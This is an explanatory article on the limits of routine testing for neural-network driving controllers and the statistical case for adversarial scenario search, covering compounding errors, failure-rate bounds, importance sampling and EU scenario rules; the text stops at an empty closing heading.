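# Limits of ordinary testing for learned controllers, and the evidence for adversarial testing

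## Learned controllers and the ways they are tested

A learned controller is a program that chooses a machine's control actions, such as steering or braking, using a rule learned from data or trial and error rather than written by an engineer. The rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers call the mapping from observations to actions a policy. Learned policies steer cars, balance walking robots and pilot drones, some only in simulation. Engineers can tell very little from a network's weights about how it will act in a given situation, so they judge it mainly by running it. Ordinarily, they run it for many hours in routine conditions and through scenarios that people have written. In adversarial testing, an algorithm chooses the scenarios by searching for failures, and proponents argue that this finds significantly more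 of them.

Car following is a small enough task to use as an example throughout. Two cars drive along a straight highway, and a policy controls the speed of the rear one. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) tested two such followers. Every 40 milliseconds, the follower receives its own speed, the difference in speed between the cars, and the time headway, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed. At 30 metres per second, a gap of 60 metres is a headway of 2 seconds, which both followers are meant to maintain.

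### How training produces a policy

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The state fully describes the situation at one moment, including both cars' positions and speeds and the road's grip. An action is something the policy can do, here pressing the gas or the brake by some amount. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The reward is a number that scores each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of what comes next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

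Real controllers rarely receive the whole state. For instance, neither follower measures road friction, so identical readings can require different braking. Santana (2025) calls this partial observability in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, and notes that designers can reduce its effects by giving the network some memory of recent observations.

In reinforcement learning the policy improves by trial and error. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so as to raise the expected sum of future rewards,

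R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and 25 decisions a second, a reward four seconds away carries about 37 percent of its full weight. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Longitudinal Control Using Advantage Actor Critic*, trained one of the two followers this way. Their reward was highest near a 2-second headway and sharply negative after a crash. Training ran for 2,500 episodes of up to five minutes, or a little over 200 hours of simulated driving, behind a lead car that made random manoeuvres and braked hard about once an hour. The follower's whole education therefore held some two hundred emergency stops. Collisions were rare enough that the team stored them separately and mixed them back into the training data, so that the network would not miss them.

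Imitation learning needs no reward. An expert, often a person, performs the task while a computer records pairs of states and actions, and training fits the network to the recording. The simplest version is behavioural cloning, which treats the problem as ordinary curve fitting. For M recorded pairs (s, a) and a policy π, it minimises the average squared difference between what the policy would do and what the expert did:

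(1/M) Σ ‖a − π(s)‖².

That formula has no term for crashing. A policy scores well if it closely copies the expert in the situations the expert encountered. The second follower, from *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019), is an imitation learner.

### Offline and online testing

Offline testing requires the fewest resources. An engineer feeds the policy readings from recorded driving and compares its outputs with the recorded actions. The outputs never take effect, so even if the policy would have braked too gently, the next reading still reflects the original driver's proper braking. In online testing, the policy's actions take effect in a simulator or on a real road, and so change the readings it receives next. Driving researchers often call offline testing open-loop and online testing closed-loop.

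The loop lets small errors accumulate. Suppose the follower brakes a little late and the headway shrinks to 1.5 seconds, closer than the expert ever drove. The network now has to act on readings unlike its training data, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the gap may shrink again. This is usually called *compounding errors*. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses the term and describes the standard remedy, which is to run the learned policy, ask the expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches, and retrain on the answers.

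Let ε be the chance of a wrong action at each step in familiar situations, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number of them would be εT. But a mistake at any step can leave the policy in unfamiliar territory for all the remaining steps, which may number nearly T, so the worst case grows as εT². With ε at one in ten thousand and T at 1,000 (40 seconds of car following), εT is 0.1 and εT² is 100. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives this quadratic worst case for behavioural cloning, but notes that practitioners have often found cloning to work well and that many benchmark tasks are much easier than the worst case.

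The worst case is more severe for continuous actions such as pedal pressure. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in operation grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the systems themselves damp out disturbances. These examples are adversarially built, so they don't predict how any particular car will behave. The paper also proves that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit this growth, and its simulations suggest that committing to several actions at a time helps too. Reinforcement learning suffers less from this mismatch between training and use because the policy trains on situations that its own actions brought about, but it can still reach situations in use that it never reached in training.

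Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how often offline and online testing disagree for three publicly available networks that steer a car from camera images. They generated 90 simulated scenarios and tested each network both ways. Offline, a network passed if its average steering error stayed below 2.5 degrees. Online, it passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two verdicts disagreed in 45.5, 63.3 and 60.0 percent of scenarios for the three networks. Of the 152 disagreements, 150 were cases that passed offline and failed online. The researchers attributed the other two to roads too short for the drift to show. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1 degree in every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre.

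Those percentages will not carry over to better controllers. Each network drove poorly in this simulator, failing online in at least 72 of the 90 scenarios, and the two tests have less room to disagree about a policy that rarely fails. The direction of the disagreement is more likely to hold, because error accumulation explains it. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as road shape or weather, under which the offline test could replace the online one. No rule they found was more than 71 percent accurate at predicting when the two tests would agree.

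Better offline measures can predict online driving scores more closely. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for recent driving systems. The traditional offline measure, distance from the recorded human path, showed no significant correlation with online driving scores across seven systems. A newer measure, which checks the planned path for collisions, road boundaries and progress, ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as online driving did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The sample is small, and some systems still changed places. One very cautious system came third offline but fifth online, where slow driving loses points. Offline scores of this kind are useful for screening, but the failures at issue in adversarial testing arise from interaction, which a recording cannot provide.

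Some test set-ups combine features of offline and online testing. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the other vehicles follow recorded paths and do not react to the tested car, which moves freely and receives fresh simulated observations. This still counts as online testing because the policy's actions change its next observation.

### Episodes, oracles and budgets

An online test consists of episodes, each of which runs from a starting condition to success, failure or a time limit. For the follower, an episode ends after five minutes or at a collision. The policy under test is called the target policy.

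An oracle is the rule for deciding whether a test episode counts as a failure. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a simple one for a two-legged robot, which fails if it falls within 300 steps. Their driving oracle is broader. The car fails if it collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps, so a car that stops safely and stays there also fails. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used six requirements, including keeping the lane, finishing on time and obeying traffic rules. The choice of oracle changes how many failures are counted. For example, an oracle that counts only collisions will pass a car that stays three metres behind another for the whole episode.

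The test budget is the total number of episodes or amount of computing time a method uses. Giamattei and colleagues allowed four hours per run. If a method must learn how to provoke failures, the episodes it uses for learning should count toward the budget, since an engineer could have used them to run additional ordinary tests.

### Who or what chooses the next scenario

Online tests differ in how the next situation is chosen. In manual testing, a person chooses it. The two followers had each gone through ten hours of manual testing, in which their developers defined the lead car's trajectories by hand, including emergency manoeuvres, and a computer randomly varied details such as top speed and timing. This is still manual testing, not random testing as the term is used here, because people decided which kinds of manoeuvre could occur.

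In random testing, a computer draws each scenario from a fixed distribution, regardless of earlier results.

Adversarial testing uses feedback or past data to choose scenarios that are likely to cause failure. In the car-following case, a second neural network can drive the lead car and receive a higher reward as the headway shrinks. Over many episodes, it learns to drive in ways that bring the follower close. Another approach is to train a failure predictor, a model that estimates how likely the policy is to fail a test before the test is run, and then test the policy on the scenarios with high estimates.

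Terminology varies between research groups. Kang and colleagues associate "adversarial testing" with methods that examine the inside of the target network, and use "fuzzing" for automated test generation that mostly works without that access. Several of their fuzzers use earlier results to guide the search, so they are adversarial in the sense above.

All three approaches normally run online. Kuutti and colleagues write in their abstract that their method found weaknesses "not evident during online testing", but by "online testing" they mean the ten hours with hand-defined trajectories. The adversarial runs were also online, with a follower reacting to a moving car in simulation, so the result does not show that closed-loop driving in general had missed the problem. The two tests differed in what controlled the lead car and in the number of hours, and any comparison has to separate the effects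 of these two differences.

### Changing the situation or corrupting the inputs

An adversary can change the situation by driving another car, moving a pedestrian or putting an obstacle in the road. It can also corrupt the policy's inputs without changing the situation, for example by adding noise to a headway reading or altering pixels in a camera image. Much of the well-known work on "adversarial examples" in image recognition corrupts inputs. Kuutti and colleagues distinguish their method from that work because the lead car really does brake and the follower's readings of it are accurate.

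General accounts of the field often group changes in the situation with false sensor readings. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, an overview of methods that need no access to a system's internals, lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather together as "disturbances". The difference hardly matters for a search algorithm, but it matters a good deal when interpreting a crash. If the follower hits a car that its sensors reported correctly, the fault may lie in its decisions. If the readings were false, the crash is evidence about how well the controller tolerates bad sensors, and its importance depends on whether such readings could occur. Fog counts as part of the situation, even though it degrades the camera image, because it is a road condition that any driver would face that day.

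A failure is valid if it happens in a permitted situation that a competent controller could have handled. Even with accurate readings, a crash may not meet this standard, because a lead car could cut in so close that no driver could stop. Kang and colleagues test for validity by giving the same scenario to a second, stronger policy and counting the failure only if that policy succeeds. An adversary may also cause many crashes by repeating one trick, so a failure counts as distinct only if it differs in behaviour or cause from those already found.

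### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Testers want to find failures so that engineers can repair the policy or decide not to use it, and a single valid crash is enough to show a weakness. They also want to estimate how often the policy will fail in use. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate techniques. The Stanford AI Lab overview adds a variant of the first, which is to search for the most probable failure.

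The estimate depends on the operating distribution, meaning how often each situation occurs in actual use. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x on real roads, and fail(x) is 1 when the policy fails in it and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is

P(failure) = Σ p(x) · fail(x).

An adversary finds more scenarios x in which the controller fails, where fail(x) = 1, but it does not measure p(x), the probability that each scenario occurs in ordinary use. If it causes 300 collisions in 1,000 episodes, that does not imply a 30 percent crash rate in ordinary use, because the adversary chose the episodes for being dangerous. Statistical methods can correct for this selection, but they need a model of p(x).

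Random testing measures the crash rate directly, but only for the distribution of conditions it samples. The ten-hour tests of the two followers drew road friction uniformly between 0.4 and 1.0, so slippery roads came up as often as dry ones. Few places have roads that are slippery that often, so a crash rate from such a test would have held for the simulator but not necessarily for real roads.

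## What probability theory says about random and targeted testing

Random testing can measure a failure rate, but a low rate takes a great many episodes to measure. Let P be the probability that the policy fails in one episode drawn from the operating distribution. The chance that it gets through one episode is then 1 − P. If the episodes are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in another, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is

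(1 − P)ⁿ.

Ten hours of car following is 120 five-minute episodes. A controller that crashes on average once in every 100 episodes has a 30 percent chance of finishing all 120 without a crash. One that crashes on average once in every 1,000 has an 89 percent chance.

### What a clean record shows

A tester can turn a clean record into an upper limit on P by asking which failure rate would make such a record only 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − P) = −2.996. For small P, ln(1 − P) is very nearly −P, so

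P ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and surgeons use it too. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to doctors who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without seeing a disastrous complication.

For 120 clean episodes, the limit is 3/120, or 2.5 percent. Ten hours of driving without a crash therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, a rate of one crash every 40 episodes, or every three hours and twenty minutes. The 95 percent level means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that P has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit, since that also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

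If each episode fails with probability P, the first failure takes 1/P episodes on average. The chance of having seen a failure after 1/P episodes is about 63 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes about 3/P episodes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) states that a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to gain confidence that a failure rate is below ε. Its example is a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company has to drive at least 100 million miles before it can justify selling the car.

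Measuring the failure rate takes longer than setting an upper bound on it. A count of x rare, independent failures has a standard deviation of about √x, so its 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x of the count. Shrinking that margin to 20 percent requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures, and therefore about 96/P episodes, where P is the probability of failure per episode.

### Miles of driving

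*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies these formulas to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a separate trial. Its benchmark is American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles an autonomous fleet would need to drive, at 95 percent confidence. The last row also requires an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

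| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures at all, that the rate is no worse than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20 percent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

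The 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. A bigger fleet would shorten the time but not the mileage. The required mileage also grows as the two rates being compared get closer. Showing a 5 percent improvement in the death rate, instead of 20 percent, would take 215 billion miles.

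Google's test cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that distance would produce 0.014 deaths on average, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had no deaths about 99 times in 100. The absence of deaths was therefore almost no evidence about how the cars' death rate compared with that of human drivers. A few million miles can be informative about crashes, which are more common, so the practical difficulty is measuring severe and rare failures.

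Simulation makes each episode easier to run but does not reduce the number required. If a follower fails once in 10,000 five-minute episodes, a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 30,000 episodes, or 2,500 hours of simulated driving. A computer cluster can run that many, but it could not easily run the roughly three billion episodes needed if the follower failed once in a billion.

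### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume independent episodes, but episodes in real tests are often very similar. Suppose the 120 episodes came from 12 scripted manoeuvres, each run ten times with small changes in speed. If those changes hardly matter, the test amounts to something closer to 12 independent trials than 120. For 12 trials, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 22 percent instead of 2.5 percent. Road miles are not fully independent either, because cars in one fleet run the same software and may drive through the same snowstorm.

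These mileage calculations also assume that the policy stays the same. Engineers who see a failure usually retrain the network, and the old version's failure-free miles count as evidence for the new one only if the retraining did no harm elsewhere. Kalra and Paddock point out that, as the cars improve, verifying each change takes many millions more miles. The human benchmark also changes, with American road deaths falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The official figures also miss many injuries and crashes.

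The assumption most often broken is that test conditions match conditions in use. In a discussion of the RAND report on a system-safety mailing list, one member calculated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough for a claim about crashes. Martyn Thomas (2016) added that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions as the comparable fleet".

### When targeted testing is faster

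The average number of tests needed to find a failure is one divided by the failure rate under the distribution the tests are drawn from. A tester can therefore find failures sooner by choosing a distribution in which they are more common. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) worked out when this helps for ordinary software. They compared operational testing, which draws inputs at the frequencies expected in use, with debug testing, which looks for failures. They analysed failures by failure region, a set of failing inputs that a single fix corrects.

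Take one failure region. Let r be the probability of hitting it in a single episode of normal use, and d the probability of hitting it in a single targeted test. After T tests, the region remains undiscovered with probability (1 − r)ᵀ under operational testing and (1 − d)ᵀ under targeted testing, so targeting wins exactly when d is larger than r. If the same budget buys T_R operational tests or T_D targeted ones, and both probabilities are small, the condition becomes

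d · T_D > r · T_R.

A targeted test that is ten times as likely to hit the region but costs twenty times as much is therefore a bad purchase.

An adversary or failure predictor also needs episodes to learn from. If training takes A episodes and produces no failure, the expected number of episodes to the first failure is A + 1/d, where d is the probability of failure in a targeted episode. Random testing takes 1/r episodes on average, where r is the probability of failure in a random episode. With r at one in 10,000 and d at one in 200, adversarial testing finds a failure sooner on average if A is below 9,800. If the policy fails once in 50 random episodes, random testing finds the first failure sooner on average than an adversary that needs thousands of training episodes. The theoretical case for targeting is therefore strongest for policies that already fail rarely.

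Targeted testing also depends on good information about where to look. A naive search gets little information because each episode returns only "pass" or "fail", and nearly all of them pass. Until it finds the first failure, the search is effectively random testing. Uesato and colleagues note that adversarial methods usually address this with expert knowledge or a graded signal, such as the headway in car following, which registers near misses as well as crashes. Their own method learns from weaker versions of the same policy, which fail more often. It works only if the final policy fails in related ways.

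Software researchers found early on that systematic testing can have a surprisingly small advantage over random testing. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, used simulations to compare random testing with partition testing, which divides the possible inputs into classes and tries at least one from each. Random testing often seemed more effective for the effort involved. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, suspected that this result depended on the particular numbers used, so they varied them. With 25 classes, of which about 2 percent nearly always failed and the rest seldom did, 32 random tests were as effective on average as 25 partition tests. Across their variations on that model, random testing was always at least 80 percent as likely as partition testing to find a failure.

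Suppose a system's inputs fall into 25 classes, all equally common in use, and the system always fails on one of them. Partition testing, which tries each class once, is certain to find the failure. Twenty-five random tests miss it with probability (24/25)²⁵, or 36 percent, so they find it 64 percent of the time. Partition testing improves the chance of finding the failure by a factor of only about 1.6, because each random test already has a 1 in 25 chance of falling in the failing class.

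The gap widens when the failing class is rare in use, since random tests seldom reach it and a partition test always does. Hamlet and Taylor modeled a case with 24 "hidden" classes and one exposed class. At low overall failure rates, partition testing was clearly superior if each hidden class had at least a 1 percent chance of failing on every input. When they cut that chance to 0.1 percent, random testing did significantly better, because nearly all the partition tests went to rare classes that worked. They concluded that the advantage comes only from extra sampling where failures can occur, so dividing up the inputs neatly has little value in itself.

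The cost of choosing tests can cancel the benefit as well. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, consider an idealised systematic method that never tests the same class twice, where every input in a class behaves alike. If the aim is to cover a share x of all inputs, meaning that this share lies in classes with at least one test, the systematic method must cost less than

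1 / (e · x · (1 − x))

times as much per test as random testing, where e is about 2.718. For x = 0.9 the limit is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic one must take less than 41, and in their simulations it often had to be considerably faster than the formula suggests.

These models show that random testing is harder to beat than intuition suggests, but they cover only testers who settle their sampling plan in advance. None includes an adversary that learns from results and can raise d as it goes, so they do not show that adversarial testing of learned controllers has only a small advantage.

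### Finding more failures while removing less risk

A tester who wants a safer product cares less about the number of failures found than about the risk left after the repairs. Frankl and colleagues made this the measure of a testing method. Suppose the program has several separate failure regions, where region i causes failures in use at rate rᵢ and a targeted test hits it with probability dᵢ. If each discovered region gets a perfect fix, the expected failure rate after T tests is

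Σ rᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

for targeted testing, and Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)ᵀ for operational testing. A region matters in proportion to how often it causes failures in use, but the adversary finds it in proportion to dᵢ, and the two need not have anything to do with each other.

Suppose the car follower has one fairly common weakness, late braking on wet roads, which causes a crash in one episode out of 1,000. It also has ten rare weaknesses that each cause a crash in one episode out of a million. An adversary triggers each rare weakness in 5 percent of its tests, but it almost never makes the road wet, so it triggers the common weakness in only one test out of 100,000. In 2,000 tests, it will almost certainly find all ten rare weaknesses, and repairing whatever it finds lowers the crash rate by about 3 percent on average. Two thousand random tests will probably find only the late braking on wet roads, but repairing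 whatever they find lowers the crash rate by about 86 percent on average.

Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which testing appears to succeed but does no real good. This can happen even when an adversary finds ten times as many failures. To rule it out, one needs to know how often the failing situations occur in use.

The comparison can also go the other way, and it can change with the number of tests. In one of their numerical examples, a program has 20 failure regions, one of them ten times as common in use as each of the others. Targeted testing is good at finding the common region but rarely finds the rest. After 400 tests, operational testing is slightly more likely to have found at least one failure (0.69 against 0.64), but targeted testing leaves a lower expected failure rate (0.00226 against 0.00250) because it tends to find the most common region. The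 two methods leave equal expected failure rates at about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, the rate is 0.0007 with operational testing and 0.0019 with targeted testing, which still leaves all 19 smaller regions in place.

For very reliable systems, the paper favors targeted testing. When the inputs that cause failures are extremely rare in use, even taken together, operational tests will almost never include one, so only targeted testing can still lead to improvements. But targeted tests alone cannot show that the system has improved.

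Two of the paper's simplifications matter for learned controllers. It treats all failures as equally harmful, although a rare failure that kills people can matter more than a common one that scratches paint. A tester can account for this by running the calculation separately for each level of severity. The paper also assumes that a fix removes its failure region and creates no new ones. This assumption is optimistic for ordinary code and more so for a neural network, because retraining changes weights that also affect the policy's behaviour in many other situations.

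### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Recall that p(x) is the probability of scenario x in actual use. The tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous ones are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure rate by q(x) changes nothing:

P = Σ p(x) · fail(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · fail(x).

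The expression on the right is an average over scenarios drawn from q, in which each failure counts as its weight, p(x)/q(x), instead of 1. If a scenario comes up fifty times as often in testing as on the road, a failure in it counts for one fiftieth. The estimate from n tests is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by n. The formula also works when chance affects the outcome, with fail(x) as the probability of failure in scenario x.

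Suppose one episode in 100 is hazardous, and the policy fails in 1 percent of hazardous episodes and never in others. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so random testing takes 10,000 episodes on average to find a failure. If half of all test episodes are hazardous instead, the failure rate in testing rises to 0.5 × 0.01, or one in 200, and finding a failure takes 200 episodes on average.

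Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. In 20,000 test episodes the tester should see about 100 failures. Their weights add up to 2, and dividing by 20,000 gives the true rate of one in 10,000. Estimating the rate with a 20 percent margin of error also takes about one-fiftieth as many episodes, because the 96 failures needed should appear in about 19,200 episodes instead of 960,000.

Uesato and colleagues derive the q that gives the estimate the least random error. It draws each scenario x in proportion to p(x) · √f(x), where f(x) is the probability that the policy fails in x. Testers don't know f, so in practice they use a learned failure predictor instead. A bad predictor makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as the predictor never gives a probability of zero to a scenario that can cause failure.

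#### When the sampler misses a region

Importance sampling can go badly wrong when that last condition fails. Suppose the follower has another weakness, in stop-and-go traffic, which makes up one episode in 500 and causes a crash in 10 percent of them. This adds two crashes per 10,000 episodes, so the true rate is three in 10,000. The test designer considers such traffic harmless and leaves it out of q. The earlier calculation doesn't change, so the estimate is still one in 10,000, a third of the true rate.

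More testing makes this worse in a sense, because the margin narrows around a wrong estimate. After 19,200 episodes, the 95 percent margin runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000, which excludes the correct answer. The test results don't reveal the error, because the weights can only correct for situations that the sampler visits.

Sampling the region very rarely is almost as bad as never sampling it. If q includes stop-and-go traffic once in 100,000 episodes, each crash there has a weight of 0.002/0.00001, or 200. About 98 percent of test campaigns with 20,000 episodes will contain no such crash and will give an estimate of one in 10,000, as before. In most of the others, a single crash will raise the estimate to about 101 in 10,000. The estimates average to the right answer over many campaigns, but a tester runs only one.

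A common safeguard is to keep some ordinary random testing. If a tenth of all episodes come from the operating distribution, q(x) is at least p(x)/10 everywhere, and no weight can exceed 10. This protects the estimate from very large errors, but concentrating the other episodes on one kind of danger still slows the discovery of others. If purely random testing would take 5,000 episodes on average to find a crash in stop-and-go traffic, it takes 50,000 when only a tenth of the episodes are random and the rest avoid slow traffic.

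### The main demonstration on vehicles

Importance sampling is harder in traffic than the example suggests, because an episode contains many decisions by several drivers. The episode's weight is the product of one ratio per decision. Each ratio is the probability that a normal driver would have acted that way divided by the probability that the test's driver would. If an adversary makes each of 1,000 successive actions 10 percent more likely than normal, the episode's weight is 1/1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴¹. Rare episodes with very large weights would have to balance such small ones, and no practical test would include any.

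One solution is to interfere only at the few moments that could affect whether a crash happens. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*, trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to interfere in this way. Their method removes from the training data the states in which nothing dangerous can develop and joins up those that remain, so that training concentrates on the decisions that could affect a crash. Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, describes the discarded data as long spans in which other road users behave responsibly, and gives a driver running a red light as an example of what is kept.

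The trained cars then drive in a "naturalistic and adversarial driving environment". It starts from a statistical model of how people normally drive, which supplies p. At critical moments the surrounding cars choose dangerous manoeuvres more often than people would, and the weights correct for the difference. If the surrounding cars change their behaviour at only three moments in an episode, the weight is a product of three ratios, which stays manageable.

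Feng and colleagues report that this made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times as efficient as testing in natural traffic. They also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, on a highway test track and an urban one, using augmented reality to add the surrounding traffic. Michigan Engineering (2023) presents lower cost as the main benefit, since a test car meets more rare events in less time.

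A speed-up of that size would reduce RAND's figure of 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. This calculation gives only a sense of scale, because the researchers did not measure the speed-up for deaths on real roads. The speed-up also depends on how rare failures are, because random testing does badly at finding rare crashes. The same adversary would show a much smaller gain against a car that crashed often.

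The result supports the claim that targeted testing can estimate a crash rate with far fewer miles than random testing. It is weaker evidence that adversarial testing finds more kinds of failure. In the track trials, the surrounding vehicles existed only in software, so the trials could test how the car planned and braked in response to them, but not whether its cameras and other sensors would have detected real ones.

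The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model of normal driving. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as drivers in the model, the estimated rate of crashes from that cause will be about half the true rate, however many episodes the tester runs. The choice of critical moments affects how quickly the tester finds weaknesses. If the surrounding cars behave normally whenever the method classifies a situation as safe, a weakness that shows up in those situations appears in the tests at its ordinary frequency. This does not bias the estimate, but finding the weakness takes about as long as with random testing.

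## Why hand-written scenarios miss failures

An engineer who writes a test scenario for a self-driving car chooses a type of situation, a few parameters to vary, a range for each and a rule for passing. One type of situation is a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead of the car being tested. The engineer might vary the difference in speed between the two cars and the time to collision, which is the gap between them divided by that difference.

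European Union law contains a pass rule for this situation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the type approval of fully automated vehicles, meaning the official permission a model needs before it goes on sale. According to the current text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is above

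v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the speed difference, β is the car's strongest braking (6 metres per second squared), ρ is the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. A shuttle with standing passengers has to brake more gently, so its threshold is 3.63 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

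### Scenario catalogues in 2026

The EU regulation lists a minimum set of such scenarios, including lane changes, turns across traffic, crossing pedestrians and motorway exits. One requirement, which fits the car follower exactly, is that the car must not hit a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has cut in. The approval authority chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature and other parameters, and can add scenarios. Manufacturers must also generate their own scenarios for "reasonably foreseeable critical situations", using expert knowledge or recorded data.

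These rules are in force. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended them to add detailed scripted tests for cars that park themselves. The tester places a small object in the car's path at eight specified positions, such as behind a curve or within a metre of the start of a ramp's constant slope, and later removes it.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved rules requiring automated cars to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must support this with evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials. The rules are set out in two parallel texts. Countries established one, a global technical regulation, on 24 June 2026, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The other, a regulation for type approval,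 was still a draft in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

Industry groups at the June meeting described both texts as based on a safety case, a manufacturer's structured argument that its system is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance in April that would let assessors consult the claims in the safety case when choosing scenarios for confirmatory tests. This is a sensible way to check the claims, but if the safety case omits a hazard, the tests could omit it too.

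Companies combine several sources of scenarios. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) reports interviews with 13 people from seven companies in Sweden and recommends combining the available approaches. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes work with 21 practitioners at a long-established car company, where many scenarios come from driving logs and engineers cannot freely modify them. The practitioners asked, among other questions, how to handle an infinite space of scenarios and what counts as enough testing. One of their two top-rated questions was how to argue that testing is complete for an end-to-end system, in which a trained network turns sensor data into driving decisions. The researchers found 1,389 papers in a literature search and judged only one relevant to that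 question.

### Hazards that nobody lists

People write scenarios for hazards they have seen or can imagine. The EU's examples include animals, debris and shopping carts. People can also find scenarios in accident records. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) uses a US government database of over 2,500 detailed crash reports, but experts need considerable time to turn such reports into simulations by hand. Most crash records also describe how human drivers fail. A learned policy can fail for reasons that would not affect a human driver, and people would not find the right test for such a failure from experience or accident records.

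*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that autopilots can pass a test and then fail it when the tester rotates the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map, keeping every relative distance and speed the same. In another test, an end-to-end autopilot called LMDrive correctly merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. With a second car added at 45 metres, behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, even though the second car did not affect whether there was room to merge ahead of the first.

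Practitioners in the 2026 review reported a more dangerous case, in which their systems had partly or entirely missed pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background. The EU's rule for crossing pedestrians specifies their speed and whether anything blocks the view, but not their clothing. An engineer could easily add clothing colour to a scenario after seeing such a failure, but would have had little reason to add it beforehand.

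### Combinations of parameters

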